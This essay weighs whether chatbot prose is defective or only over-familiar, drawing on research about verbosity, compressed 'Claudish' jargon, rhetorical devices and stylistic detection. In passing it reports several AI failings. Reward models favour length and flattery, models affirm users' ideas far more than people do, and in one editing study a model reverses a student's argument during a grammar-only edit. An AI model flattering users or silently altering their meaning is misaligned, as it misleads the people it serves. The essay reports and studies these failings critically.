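# Is chatbot prose flawed or only distinctive? The complaint that it says too little in too many words

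## What the complaint says and how chatbots come to write

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that answer questions in ordinary written language. Each runs on a large language model, a statistical model of text that produces an answer one word, or piece of a word, at a time. The answers have a recognisable house style, meaning the habits of wording, structure and tone that a model shows by default on any subject. Many people who read a lot of this prose dislike it, and a common complaint is that it offers too little useful content for the effort of reading it. This is the signal-to-noise complaint, and it covers at least four charges, two of which are opposites.

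Suppose someone wants to count the lines in a text file. On a Mac or a Linux machine the whole answer is one command, `wc -l file.txt`. A long-winded chatbot answer goes something like this:

> Great question! Counting lines is a common task when working with text files, and there are several ways to approach it depending on your needs. The most robust and widely trusted option is the wc utility: simply run wc -l file.txt in your terminal. Keep in mind that results may vary with how your file is formatted. Would you like me to walk you through some alternatives?

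Most of that paragraph is padding, words the reader doesn't need. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, put almost the same request to 76 models, as one of 304 prompts that call for a short reply. For each prompt they wrote a minimal sufficient answer, the shortest answer that is still correct, clear and enough for the person asking. For the line count, that answer is the fourteen-character command. When they asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model from 2023, replied with one word. DeepSeek-v3.2 added accurate details about Jupiter's diameter, mass, composition and famous storm, then correctly repeated that Jupiter was the largest. A columnist in Fast Company Middle East makes a similar complaint about "needless explanations, obvious caveats" and detours.

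A separate complaint is that chatbot prose is generic. "There are several ways to approach it depending on your needs" could answer a question about mortgages or knitting. Shortening it to "It depends on your needs" still leaves it generic. This complaint may apply less to newer models. *LLM assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes older chat models as strikingly "mode-collapsed", meaning stuck in a narrow range of possible answers, compared with models from early 2026. That is one attentive reader's impression from samples.

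Another complaint is that chatbot prose persuades by the wrong means. "Most robust and widely trusted" makes the command sound safe without giving any reason to think it is. If `-l` were replaced with `-w`, the paragraph would sound just as confident, but the command would count words. Borisov and colleagues cite an experiment by Chiang and Lee in which GPT-4, acting as judge, tended to prefer a long answer even when it was wrong and the short one was right. Because the judge was a machine, the result does not show that length sways people in the same way. Layout may have a similar effect. The blogger at slhck.info (2026) suspects that the polished web pages chatbots now produce make their contents seem more credible than they should.

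The last charge is over-compression, the opposite of padding, in which meaning is packed into so few words that the reader has to work to recover it. The same blogger quotes a line that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, wrote while working on some code: "Cap the study-lifecycle handlers so a hung study can't wedge the deep-link". Programmers have nicknamed the style "Claudish". In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng describes it as compact technical vocabulary ("gated on", "load-bearing") in very concise statements about fairly complicated relationships. Anthropic acknowledges something close to this in *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, a guide for developers, which warns that after long stretches of work the model can produce "dense arrow-chain shorthand" and refer to thinking that the user never saw.

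A single answer can be both padded and too compressed. In *Asides on AI prose quality*, a thread on the Julia programming language forum, a programmer describes skimming fluff and then having to ask for the substance, which the model had squeezed into "one obtuse word".

People often call all of this "slop", a loose term for unwanted, low-quality text that seems machine-made. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people from fields such as writing, journalism, linguistics and philosophy what they meant by the term. Nine mentioned irrelevance, seven factual errors, seven repetition, five verbosity and five a low density of content. None of the resulting categories covers text that is too dense. The nearest, needlessly complex vocabulary, came up once. The complaint that text is too compressed seems to be newer and to come mostly from people who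 work with coding agents, models that carry out long programming tasks on their own.

### What counts as signal

The phrase "signal-to-noise" comes from engineering, where it means the ratio of the wanted signal's power to the background noise's power. A radio engineer can calculate this ratio because they know what the transmission was meant to carry and have instruments to measure both quantities. In prose, the wanted part of an answer depends on who is asking and what they already know, and no instrument measures it, so the phrase is used here as a metaphor rather than a measurement.

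Stated precisely, the vague caveat in the long answer above is that `wc -l` counts line breaks, so it misses a last line that does not end in one. This is padding for most people who ask the question, but it is the answer for someone whose total keeps coming out one short. *Can LLM chat be less prolix*, another forum post, shows the mismatch from the expert's side. Its writer had told the chatbots, in the settings meant for such details, about a computer science degree and more than 30 years of programming, but they still gave the steps for creating a two-line shell script, which a beginner would have wanted.

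Short answers can also leave out what some readers need. Normcore Tech's *Write for people* (2026), an issue of a programming newsletter, praises "Bumped dependencies" as a description of a code change and contrasts it with a machine-made version that begins "Performed a scheduled dependency refresh as part of ongoing maintenance practices". That verdict is hard to argue with when the readers are programmers, but anyone else needs to learn that dependencies are the outside packages a program relies on and that bumping them means updating them. The bloated version also includes the fact that only minor and patch-level updates went in, which a maintainer looking for the change that broke the program might want to know.

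So the obvious test for padding, which is to cut words and see what is lost, depends on who is reading. One participant in the Julia thread happened to try this test by having a language model reduce another's complaint about AI prose to one sentence, then asking whether anything was lost. The person who wrote the complaint replied that the summary had lost the main point, which was that AI prose is poorly organised, with details stressed and central ideas buried, and had turned it into a remark about length. The first participant answered that the original complaint had never included that point. They did not settle the disagreement.

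Professional editors also disagree about whether a text is slop, even when they mark many of the same passages as bad. Shaib and colleagues had three copy-editors mark the bad passages in news articles and in answers to search queries. Depending on the pair, between 64% and 80% of the passages one editor marked overlapped with the other's. But the editors agreed on whether a whole text was slop about as often as they would have by chance, and a measure that allows for how few texts got the label showed only slightly more agreement.

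Over-compression belongs under the same complaint as padding because the complaint concerns the reader's effort as well as the number of words. Decoding twelve compressed words can take a reader two minutes, as long as skimming four hundred padded ones. In its suggested instructions for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic writes, "Being readable and being concise are different things, and readability matters more." It advises keeping answers short by choosing what to include, while leaving the sentences whole.

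Predictability is a poor test of whether text is noise, though chatbot prose is often predictable and readers do get bored. A random string such as `x9Qf7#kd` is about as unpredictable as text can be, and nobody learns anything from it. Predictable text can also be useful. Any astronomer could predict the word "Jupiter", but for a child doing homework it is the whole answer. Even a reader who is fairly sure that the flag is `-l` may need to see it to be certain. Shaib and colleagues measure density partly by how hard each successive word is to predict. The random string would score very well on that measure alone, so it matters that they also measure how many ideas a passage expresses for its length.

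### How a chatbot is made

To make a chatbot, a company first trains a model to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, at every point in an enormous quantity of text. After each prediction, the training process slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more likely. By the end, the model gives "Jupiter" a very high probability after the words "The largest planet in our solar system is". To produce text, a program picks a token from the model's predictions, adds it to the text so far, and repeats. A model at this stage is called a base model, and it makes a poor assistant. Given only a question, it may continue with more questions, because questions in its training text often come in lists.

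All later training is called post-training. It commonly begins with supervised examples. People, or now often other models, write good answers to sample requests, and the model is trained to predict those answers. The method is the same as before, but it uses a much narrower range of text, and the model learns to answer questions in roughly the style of the examples.

The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The model produces two or more answers to a request and a person picks the better one. People can't judge every answer that training requires, so the company trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers they would pick. The reward model scores the chatbot's answers, and training shifts the chatbot towards whatever scores well. But the reward model may have learned the wrong pattern from people's choices. The best-known case is length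 bias, a tendency to favour longer answers even when the extra text adds nothing. Shaib and colleagues cite research in which reward models also gave too much weight to structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. If that is right, such a model would have rewarded several features of the long answer about `wc`.

A later addition is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses tasks whose results a computer can check, such as a sum or a piece of code with tests. The model works through the problem, often at great length, and the score depends only on whether the result is right, not on how the working reads to a person.

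Companies mix and repeat these stages and seldom publish the full details, so outsiders can't easily trace a habit to one of them. The slhck.info blogger describes asking Claude for a corrected version of a report and getting one written for someone who already knew the old version. One heading said that "the Cause and the Lever Were Misstated", though the readers had never heard of either. The blogger guesses that reinforcement learning concentrates on edits to code, where describing only the change works well. The guess is reasonable but unconfirmed. Normcore Tech blames an earlier stage, where the objective was to complete sentences and human understanding played no part. That is accurate for a base model. RLHF does aim at human approval, as the newsletter's own definition makes clear, though a person can approve of an answer without understanding it.

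### Three positions, and the word "fundamental"

Some critics think chatbot prose is flawed and would serve readers badly even if they had never seen a chatbot before. Others think it is competent but too familiar, because the same few styles are now everywhere and any writer's habits would grate if repeated that often. Still others object that it lacks an author, a person who thought the matter through and takes responsibility for the result.

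Most people who complain make more than one of these objections. *The LLM Style* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2026) quotes the editor Eve Fairbanks, who objects that AI writing has "no underlying deliberative reasoning process, no train of thought", which criticizes both the prose and the absence of a thinker. The slhck.info post makes all three objections. It lists defects, compares Claude to a partner one has fallen out of love with, and tells people who send out machine text that "if you ask for human attention, show human effort". *Keep them short*, a post by another blogger, makes mostly the third objection, which has little to do with the quality of the sentences. Its writer now starts skimming any long post after two paragraphs, unless the author is someone already trusted not to use a language model, and admits that a skimmed post may not be machine-made.

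Repeated exposure to chatbot prose wears out some readers' patience, but it also teaches others to read it. Deng observes that people who get used to Claudish can take in an agent's technical output at once, and he has caught himself using its expressions.

Whether the problem is "fundamental" depends on which of three things the word means. It can mean that the technology cannot avoid the fault. For padding, this is already false, because one model that answers "Jupiter" and stops refutes it. Borisov and colleagues also conclude that needless length is not an inherent consequence of scale. *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?*, an essay about the generation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, calls chatbot writing awful but blames RLHF rather than the underlying model. Neither point answers Fairbanks's objection, because if prose is defective when there is no thinking behind it, a shorter version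 is defective too.

The word can also mean that today's models have the fault by default. There is better evidence on this, and it shows that the defaults differ between models. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* tells developers that the model's answers run longer than those of earlier Opus models and that a short instruction to be concise is effective. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* describes its recent models as generally less verbose, with Opus 5 as the exception. Anthropic's Chinese-language guide *為 Claude Fable 5.1 撰寫提示* ("Prompting Claude Fable 5.1") reports that the model produces few clichés and little unexplained jargon, but in some cases longer sentences and fewer paragraph breaks than Fable 5. It offers developers an instruction against "mannered prose", such as writing "a dial worth turning" for "a parameter worth varying". In all three guides Anthropic is describing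 its own products, and it gives no figures. Users report less success with instructions. The programmer of 30 years had asked for brevity in the settings and found that it helped but did not fix the problem, and the slhck.info blogger found that asking for plain English did not always work.

"Fundamental" can also express only strong dislike. Dislike matters to a company with customers, but it does not show that the prose failed to serve its purpose. The person who scrolled past "Great question!" to find the command still got the lines counted. A survey of tastes cannot measure what that person lost beyond a few seconds and some goodwill.

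## The case that the prose is flawed

Critics who call chatbot prose flawed must show that it fails at something. Eve Fairbanks, who often works with well-known authors, finds that it gives her nothing to edit. In The Atlantic's *The Biggest Tell That Something Was Written By AI* (2026), she describes a kind of submission she began receiving in the spring of 2026, with perfectly clean copy, evenly paced paragraphs, and a tone that was "simultaneously breezy and grandiose".

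Fairbanks starts her explanation with how people write. They stop, judge what they have and turn back, and she thinks that getting stuck is often a sign that the idea is wrong. She once tore up 90 percent of a book manuscript after reaching a dead end. Ten years ago she drafted an email to make up with a boyfriend, couldn't get the phrasing right, and only much later realized she hadn't meant it. These reversals determine what ends up in the finished text, though readers can't see them. Where a person would get stuck, a chatbot continues within seconds, and it seldom objects to a bad premise. Fairbanks cites research from Stanford and Carnegie Mellon in which leading models affirmed users' ideas 49 percent more than people did.

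This is why Fairbanks thinks nobody can really argue with the result. An editor with a weak human draft can work out what the writer was trying to show, find the step that failed and repair it. In AI text, she writes, the tone, wording, structure, argument and facts are all "equally off", which leaves her "nowhere to begin".

She tried this on ChatGPT Pro, which had offered to be rude about "market delusions wearing a little tech-futurist hat". When she asked why the hat was little, it replied that this was funnier, because the delusion would look like "a raccoon that found a conference badge". She asked why it had chosen a raccoon and not a frog. It said that frogs have "existential agency, while raccoons have logistical agency", but agreed when she suggested that the raccoon made no sense.

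The exchange is better evidence about ChatGPT's explanations than about its prose. A little hat is an ordinary comic touch, and a human humorist might not be able to explain it either. Lawyers, Guns & Money points out that Fairbanks asked a predictive system to predict text about its own earlier predictions, and says ChatGPT did that well enough. The blog also questions whether AI writing looks uncanny to people who don't work with text all day. Its doubt may be justified, but that is a weak defence, because when an argument is missing a step, the readers who don't notice are worse off than the editor who does.

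A professional editor can probably find places to begin in a machine-written paragraph. For *Can AI writing be salvaged*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu hired professional writers to edit such paragraphs in several creative genres. The writers agreed on the undesirable habits, which the researchers sorted into seven categories, including clichés and unnecessary exposition. An essay whose author never worked out what to argue is harder to fix, because rewording it won't supply the argument.

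### Details and central ideas

One poster on the Julia programming forum complains about emphasis in AI prose and, in *I don’t want to read LLM output*, calls it "incredibly dense and meandering at the same time". The length of a post used to give this reader some idea of how much was in it, but no longer does.

A software announcement might read, "This version adds configurable logging, improves error messages, changes the default time zone to UTC and refreshes the documentation theme." The sentence is short and accurate, but it gives the time-zone change, which could shift every timestamp in a user's records, the same weight as the new theme. Cutting words wouldn't fix that. The writer has to put the important change first, which requires knowing how people use the software.

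One participant in *Asides on AI prose quality* replied that "most writing is longer than it needs to be, including yours", but this doesn't answer a complaint about emphasis. A reader in *I don’t want to read LLM output* offered a better defence, saying they liked the detailed feature lists and thought recent announcements were much better than the previous year's. A flat list suits someone who only wants to know whether a package has a certain feature.

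The critic also suspected that AI prose lacks "a notion of what is actually important". *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) tested something close to this by having 13 models summarise technical texts and meeting transcripts in 10 to 200 words. The shortest summaries show what a model ranks highest, because it has to drop the rest. In summaries of clinical trial reports, the topic and medical condition appeared even at 10 words, while the study design and statistical significance mostly appeared only at 100 words or more. The models ranked information consistently from one run to the next, but their rankings matched those of 18 human experts only weakly, and their direct ratings of importance did not match what they kept. These models were from 2024 or earlier, and summarising is easier than composing because the source already has an order. Still,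 the result suggests a milder version of the charge, that models have a sense of what is important but it often differs from the reader's.

Some evidence also comes from texts that models compose themselves. In *Beyond the Final Actor*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2026) split texts into clauses and labeled how each connects to the others. Human texts had more links that attribute a claim to a source or place events in time, while machine texts had more that elaborate on the previous point or give a cause. The researchers call the machine texts' structure flatter. The extra elaboration fits the Julia complaint, but the extra causes fit less well with the idea that the prose contains no reasoning.

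Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, measured where writers put their emphasis. The study compared 75 essays by experts, 75 by non-experts and 75 by four recent models, looking for rhetorical devices such as the rhetorical question and the tricolon, a run of three parallel items. Machine essays averaged 7.1 tricolons and the experts' essays 3.7, though the experts asked more than twice as many rhetorical questions. To see whether the devices clustered, Bakhshi divided each essay into K stretches of up to 50 words and calculated

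−Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ / log₂ K,

where pₖ is the share of the essay's devices that fall in stretch k. A score of 1 means that the devices are spread perfectly evenly, and 0 means that they all fall in one stretch. The machine essays averaged 0.75, the non-experts' 0.70 and the experts' 0.67. Bakhshi's interpretation is that experts save their devices for the points where the argument needs them, while models use them out of habit.

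A weakness of the score is that it also depends on the number of devices. An essay of 16 stretches with four devices cannot score above 0.5, however evenly the devices are spread. A language model also did the labelling, without a full check against human coders. On some measures the groups hardly differed. For example, about three-quarters of the machine essays ended in a tidy resolution, compared with two-thirds of the experts' essays.

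Bakhshi's example of a wasteful sentence is easier to judge. After listing six settings, from hiring to educational assessment, a model wrote that algorithmic systems raise "profound, multi-dimensional, and deeply interconnected questions about equity". Its main claim is that these systems raise questions about equity, which few readers would dispute. The list does tell a newcomer where the systems are used, but the three adjectives could be cut.

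### Repetition and failed images

One defender on the Julia forum compared disliking AI prose to disliking jazz. A commenter on LessWrong rejected that kind of answer and argued that the style is bad for non-aesthetic reasons. The commenter was criticising a post in recognisable chatbot style that used a landscape with wells to describe how language models settle into the role of an assistant. One short passage began by saying that the landscape stays the same while "you" find a path through it, and later added, "The landscape hasn't changed. You found a gap in it." The commenter asked why the point needed repeating, and why in different words. New wording makes a careful reader check for a new meaning, which this repetition didn't have.

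*Machines in the Crowd* (2025) found signs of repetition on a larger scale. Machine-generated comments on Reddit were longer and harder to read than human ones, and compression software could shrink them more, which usually indicates repetition. Longer texts tend to compress better, so length may explain some of that gap. Human comments also conveyed more factual knowledge.

The LessWrong commenter had a more damaging example. The same post described a "random walk" that "wanders", apparently across the landscape, which the post had defined as a set of probabilities that the model recalculates at every token. That landscape would change with each step, leaving nothing stable to walk across. The sentence sounds like an explanation, but it gives a false idea to anyone who pictures the walk.

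*[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*, another LessWrong post, applies the same literal reading to images in fiction. Ursula Le Guin's wizard warns that "To light a candle is to cast a shadow". Anyone who has used a candle knows that this is true, so the image supports the warning that magic has side effects. Claude's version has healers teach that every remedy has a cost, because "A fever brought down will rise again somewhere". The critic objects that this is a recurrence rather than a cost, and that nothing explains how it would happen. That seems a little harsh for a story about magic, since Le Guin doesn't explain her magic either. Claude's image isn't a mistake, though it supports its point less well than hers does.

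Failed parallels do more harm in explanation. In the comments, the critic picks out a ChatGPT description of America as "more moralistic than Europe, more religious in structure than it admits". The first phrase compares America with Europe, while the second has the same form but compares America with its own account of itself. The items after that, such as "less rooted", leave out what America is being compared with. A reader who wants to know how America differs from Europe has to guess which items describe that difference.

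The critic overreaches in claiming that none of the seven sentences in another passage, where Claude describes a man who writes letters with several meanings at once, justifies any other. The passage calls ambiguity a matter of survival and then explains that people who speak plainly don't get to speak for long. A commenter traces the same line of thought and calls the passage really good.

### One passage, sentence by sentence

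The same post reprints a piece of popular science that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote when asked to rewrite a paragraph by the astronomer Carl Sagan in its own voice. Claude's version has four sentences and 65 words.

According to the opening sentence, there is "something astonishing" in the fact that our matter comes from dying stars, and "the calcium in our bones" formed in them billions of years before Earth existed. The calcium is an example of that matter, so the two parts make one claim. The example is the better half because it includes a substance and a rough date, while "something astonishing" is only a cue for how to react.

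The next claim is "The universe is not indifferent to us", and the reason given is that "we are made of it". This doesn't follow, because a thing can be made of something that is indifferent to it, as bread is made mostly of flour. The sentence ends by calling us "continuous with" the universe, which repeats the point about what we are made of, so its only new claim is the unsupported one about indifference.

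In the next sentence, to understand this "is not to feel small", though nobody had mentioned feeling small. This sets up the last sentence, where to understand is "to feel implicated in something vast". "Implicated" is an odd word for that conclusion, since it usually suggests guilt.

After cutting, this remains:

> The calcium in our bones formed in stars billions of years before Earth existed. Knowing this can make a person feel part of something vast.

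This 25-word version loses the general point about the rest of our matter, the contrast with feeling small, and most of the rhythm.

Sagan's paragraph has some of the same habits, including a "not only" at the start and a list of three, "the intricacy, beauty, and subtlety of life". With just as much cut, Sagan still argues that science is a source of spirituality, because grasping the scale of the universe and the complexity of life makes us feel both elated and humble, and that feeling is spiritual. A reader can dispute this by denying that elation and humility are enough to make a feeling spiritual. Claude's passage reduces to a fact and a feeling, which leaves little to dispute, as Fairbanks would expect. Even so, 65 percent of the people who took a New York Times quiz preferred Claude's passage to Sagan's. If they wanted wonder, the cut version of Claude's passage would have served them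 worse. Only the claim about indifference is a mistake regardless of the purpose.

### When a model edits someone else's writing

Changing what a person meant is a more serious fault than wasting a reader's time. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) examines new essays, edits to old ones and scientific peer reviews for this fault.

For the new essays, 100 native English speakers in the United States wrote on whether money leads to happiness. Of these, 55 chosen at random could use GPT-4o-mini however they liked. Among those 55, 28 generated less than 40 percent of their text with it, and their essays resembled those of the 45 people who had no model. The other 27 relied on it heavily. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9 percent higher in this group than among people without a model. The heavy users also rated their essays as less creative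 and much less in their own voice, but were just as satisfied with them.

Access to the model was assigned at random, but participants chose how much to use it. Those with no firm view about money and happiness may have been more willing to let the model write the essay, and that alone could produce more neutral essays.

The editing experiment avoids this problem because it starts from existing essays. In 2021, before ChatGPT, 86 university students wrote opinion pieces about self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from correcting the grammar to expanding the essay. They compared the results using embeddings, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content lie close together. The students'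 own revisions moved their essays a short way in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction.

This happened even when the models were told to make only minimal edits. They still cut pronouns by 31 to 56 percent and increased adjectives by 40 to 87 percent. The expert's comments may have encouraged some rewriting, but emotional language shifted even more without them. Embeddings respond to tone and vocabulary as well as content, so some of the movement may reflect style.

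A student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars and that "perhaps" America was not ready for them. Asked to fix the grammar, Claude Haiku reversed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It also dropped the "perhaps" and kept the conclusion that America is not ready, which no longer follows. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but Abdulhai and colleagues describe changed conclusions as frequent.

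Li and colleagues found, somewhat reassuringly, that the structure of human writing mostly survives when a model polishes it. On a scale where 1 means an identical mix of links between clauses, human texts averaged 0.92 when compared with their polished versions and 0.84 when compared with fully machine-generated texts. But the student's sentence could pass this test too, because the reversed reason is still a reason and is still in the same place.

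The peer reviews came from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Abdulhai and colleagues compared reviews of about 9,000 papers, each of which had one review by a person and one that detection software attributed entirely to a model. The machine reviews gave slightly higher scores, averaging 4.43 against 4.13, although the paper's abstract puts the gap at a full point. People were 58 percent more likely to list clarity as a weakness, while models were 136 percent more likely to comment on reproducibility. These differences matter to scientists, but they are weak evidence about prose, because a well-written review can also stress reproducibility.

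### Failure, taste and corporate prose

A fault in communication leaves the reader with a wrong belief or without something they needed. The reversed reason in the student's essay and the random walk across ground that won't stay still both do this, as does a buried time-zone change for anyone who relies on the timestamps. These would be faults in anyone's writing, even if the reader liked the style. How often they happen is much less clear, because Bakhshi, Li and Abdulhai all measured texts and not what readers took from them.

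The breezy tone and the habit of grouping things in threes are closer to matters of taste. Whether the loss of pronouns is a flaw depends on the kind of text. An opinion piece usually suffers when the writer's own experience disappears, but installation instructions may not.

Much of the rest also applies to ordinary corporate prose. Company announcements were padded, vaguely uplifting and badly ordered long before chatbots existed. The complaint about metaphors is old too. *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose* quotes George Orwell's "Politics and the English Language", a 1946 essay about human writers whose examples included work by professors. Orwell thought clashing metaphors showed that a writer was not really thinking, which is close to what Fairbanks says about chatbots.

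So these faults aren't unique to chatbots, although readers lose just as much when the writer is a chatbot. Press officers often bury important changes, but the edit to the student's essay is different, because any proofreader who reversed a writer's argument while correcting the grammar would have made a serious mistake.

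## The case that the prose is only distinctive and over-familiar

In July 2026 an OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon argued that chatbot writing styles are basically fine, and that their mannerisms grate because heavy users see so much of them. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, said more bluntly that slop is what is common rather than what is bad.

Ball's version is partly a claim about the word "slop", and it doesn't cover everything people mean by it. Some of the experts whom Shaib and colleagues asked about slop meant factual errors, which are bad even when they are rare. If roon's version is right, a person who has never used a chatbot should find its answers perfectly acceptable, and should like the same kind of answer less after a few months of daily use.

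Over-familiarity is a believable explanation, given how much chatbot prose a regular user can read. Someone who reads 5,000 words of chatbot answers every working day gets through about 1.25 million words a year, as much as a dozen novels. Few people have read that much by any one human writer, and those who have were usually reading for pleasure rather than for help with a practical task.

One reply to this argument was that volume alone can't spoil a style, because some prolific columnists keep their readers for decades. This reply is somewhat weak, because readers drop the columnists who bore them, so the ones they still read after twenty years are those who didn't. Chatbot prose is harder to drop when it arrives in colleagues' emails. Still, the reply gives a reason to think that variety matters as well as volume. In Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #176 Part 1*, a reader is impressed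 by the first story that Claude Fable writes, then notices that it keeps writing similar ones. Mowshowitz answers that most human authors do the same.

The style can become familiar after very little exposure. Astral Codex Ten's *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes* quotes a remark about R1, a model from early 2025, that about ten samples are enough to recognise its style on sight. Asking it for another story brings "the same stuff again, smeared around your plate a bit". If ten stories are enough, the problem has more to do with the narrow range of the writing than with how much of it someone has read.

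The best anecdote for roon's side comes from *July 2026 News*, in which the blogger Gwern (2026) describes reading Terry Pratchett's novel *Mort* for the first time and barely tolerating the prose, which now sounds like Claude trying to be witty. The novel dates from 1987, so only the reader can have changed. But Gwern had already tired of Pratchett's formulaic humour as a child, long before chatbots, so exposure to chatbot prose didn't create the complaint, though it may have sharpened it.

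### Old devices

Many of the devices that readers now treat as signs of machine writing are very old. The linguist Colin Gorrie, in *Why ChatGPT writes like that*, finds antithesis ("not peace, but a sword") in the Bible, tricolons in Caesar and the Declaration of Independence, and nested parallel phrases in Churchill. Correcting oneself with a stronger statement has a Greek name, epanorthosis, and Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, gives an example from Cicero's attack on Catiline: "Lives? Nay, he even comes into the Senate." The computer scientist Shreya Shankar's essay *Writing in the Age of LLMs* defends many of the flagged devices as sound rhetoric. When a LessWrong post, *LLM style slop is absolutely everywhere*, complained about such patterns, a commenter asked how its writer could rule out "artisanal human-written clickbait", since many of the styles are older than the models.

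Good writers' use of a rhetorical device shows only that it can work. Gorrie rewrites Alexander Pope's "To err is human; to forgive, divine" as a chatbot might put it: "Forgiveness isn't human — it's divine." Pope makes two claims and leaves the reader to notice the contrast. The rewrite drops the claim about error and uses half its length to deny that forgiveness is human.

Gorrie's view falls between roon's and the critics'. He asked Claude Sonnet 4 for a letter persuading a friend to move to another city, and it wrote about Portland and its artists, writers and makers. He found nothing wrong with any one of the letter's parallel phrases, but found their effect monotonous. The pattern becomes over-familiar within a page, so even someone who had never seen a chatbot could feel it.

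### English learned for an examination

For some people, chatbot style is the English they learned at school. Marcus Olang, in *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT*, describes working for days on a proposal and getting it back with a request for "a more human touch", because it sounded like ChatGPT. Olang attributes the resemblance to the composition paper in the Kenya Certificate of Primary Education, a forty-minute test that could decide which secondary school a child went to. Pupils learned to open with a proverb and return to it at the end. They kept lists of "wow words" and wrote "strode purposefully" instead of "walked". Balanced sentences, linking phrases, groups of three and "not only X, but also Y" all earned marks. Olang traces this style to the formal English of colonial administrators and headmasters, which Kenyan schools kept after independence as a mark of education.

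The essay argues convincingly that it is unsafe to infer from a text's style that a machine wrote it. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) tested such an inference in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, while studying the phrase "rather than" in research papers on language technology. They showed two readers short passages and asked them to guess whether a person or a model had written each one. Both readers took "rather than" as a sign of a model, but neither could tell papers written by GPT models from papers published in 2019.

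Suspicion of AI use can cost a writer money. According to Pan African Review's *AI learned from human writers. Now human writers are on trial*, Falade's novel drew an offer of more than $2 million before the writer's agents withdrew the book, saying they could no longer authenticate how it had developed. Falade denies using AI and says racial bias shaped the response. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) describes a similar dispute over the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir, the Caribbean regional winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Whether or not either writer used AI, a suspicion based on resemblance is hard to disprove.

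The essay is weaker as a defence of chatbot answers. Olang recalls that the topic of a composition was "almost irrelevant" and that execution was the real test. An examiner may want that, but someone asking how to fix a leaking boiler needs useful content. But the critics' taste for short, casual sentences is also local. Olang asks why informality and American colloquialisms should count as the human way to write, and critics who call chatbot prose stiff or formal may sometimes be objecting to somebody's dialect.

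### How distinct the style is

Measurements confirm the distinctive style that readers notice in chatbot prose. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of thousands of English texts, ranging from podcast transcripts to academic articles. They gave six models the first passage and asked for 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction. Then they compared each model's text with the human's second passage on 66 features of grammar and vocabulary.

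GPT-4o used present participial clauses at 5.3 times the human rate. One of its sentences reads, "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." It used nominalizations, which are nouns like "development" that are made from verbs or adjectives, about twice as often as people did. It used the passive voice without a named agent, which style guides often warn against, at half the human rate. The word "tapestry" appeared in 23 percent of its passages. A program given only counts of such features mistook 4.2 percent of the machine passages for human ones and 9.8 percent of the human passages for machine ones.

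These models date from 2024, and favourite words change quickly, but the finding about genre may last longer. "Tapestry" and "palpable" are ordinary enough in a novel but conspicuous in a news report, and the models used them in both. The models still reverted towards their own style when given 500 words in the right style and told to match it.

These results fit badly with Olang's suggestion that ChatGPT sounds like a star pupil because it learned from an enormous library of formal writing. The base versions of Llama 3 had learned from that kind of library, yet they stayed fairly close to human rates. The assistant versions departed from them much further. The study's limited sample of human writing is a better point in Olang's favor. One of its two collections comes from a corpus of American English, and the researchers made no comparison with Kenyan writing. The gap might be smaller if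 the models were compared with Kenyan examination scripts, though nobody knows by how much.

How distinct the style looks also depends on which texts are compared. Two passages by the same person also differ, so *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) measures a model's shift against the normal difference between consecutive human passages. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found a much fainter signal in scientific writing that a model had only modified. Given one original and one modified text, a test based on its linguistic features would pick out the modified one about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

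Human and machine writing are easiest to tell apart in fiction, even when the wording is ignored. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) took 10,272 published short stories, had a model work out a writing prompt for each, and gave the prompts to five other models, which produced 51,336 stories. A language model then coded every story for 304 features, such as whether the plot has flashbacks. Using only the features that concern storytelling, not style, a classifier told human from machine stories with a score of 93.2 out of 100. Removing clichés and overwritten passages from a sample of the machine stories did little to disguise them.

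404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad* treats the study's result as a verdict on quality, but being easy to detect doesn't make a story bad. A handwriting expert can identify who wrote a letter without judging whether it is worth reading. If being easy to tell apart made stories bad, the human stories would be bad too, because they are just as easy to tell from the AI ones.

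Calling chatbot prose worse, and not only different, requires a further premise about how the difference affects readers. Russell and colleagues offer some candidates. For example, narrators state the theme outright in 77 percent of the machine stories, and many readers would rather work it out for themselves. But narrators also do this in 52 percent of the human stories, which came from published books by writers such as Stephen King and Joyce Carol Oates. Stating the theme can't always be a fault if so many of these published stories do it.

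### Correct but unneeded

Counting how often a device appears also can't show whether it was needed. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two questions for the Mandarin form of "not X, but Y". Their example sentence tells a computer user that the bottleneck is not the processor but the disk. If the user has just said that a faster processor didn't help, the correction is useful. If nobody has mentioned the processor, the sentence is true and well formed but denies something nobody had suggested.

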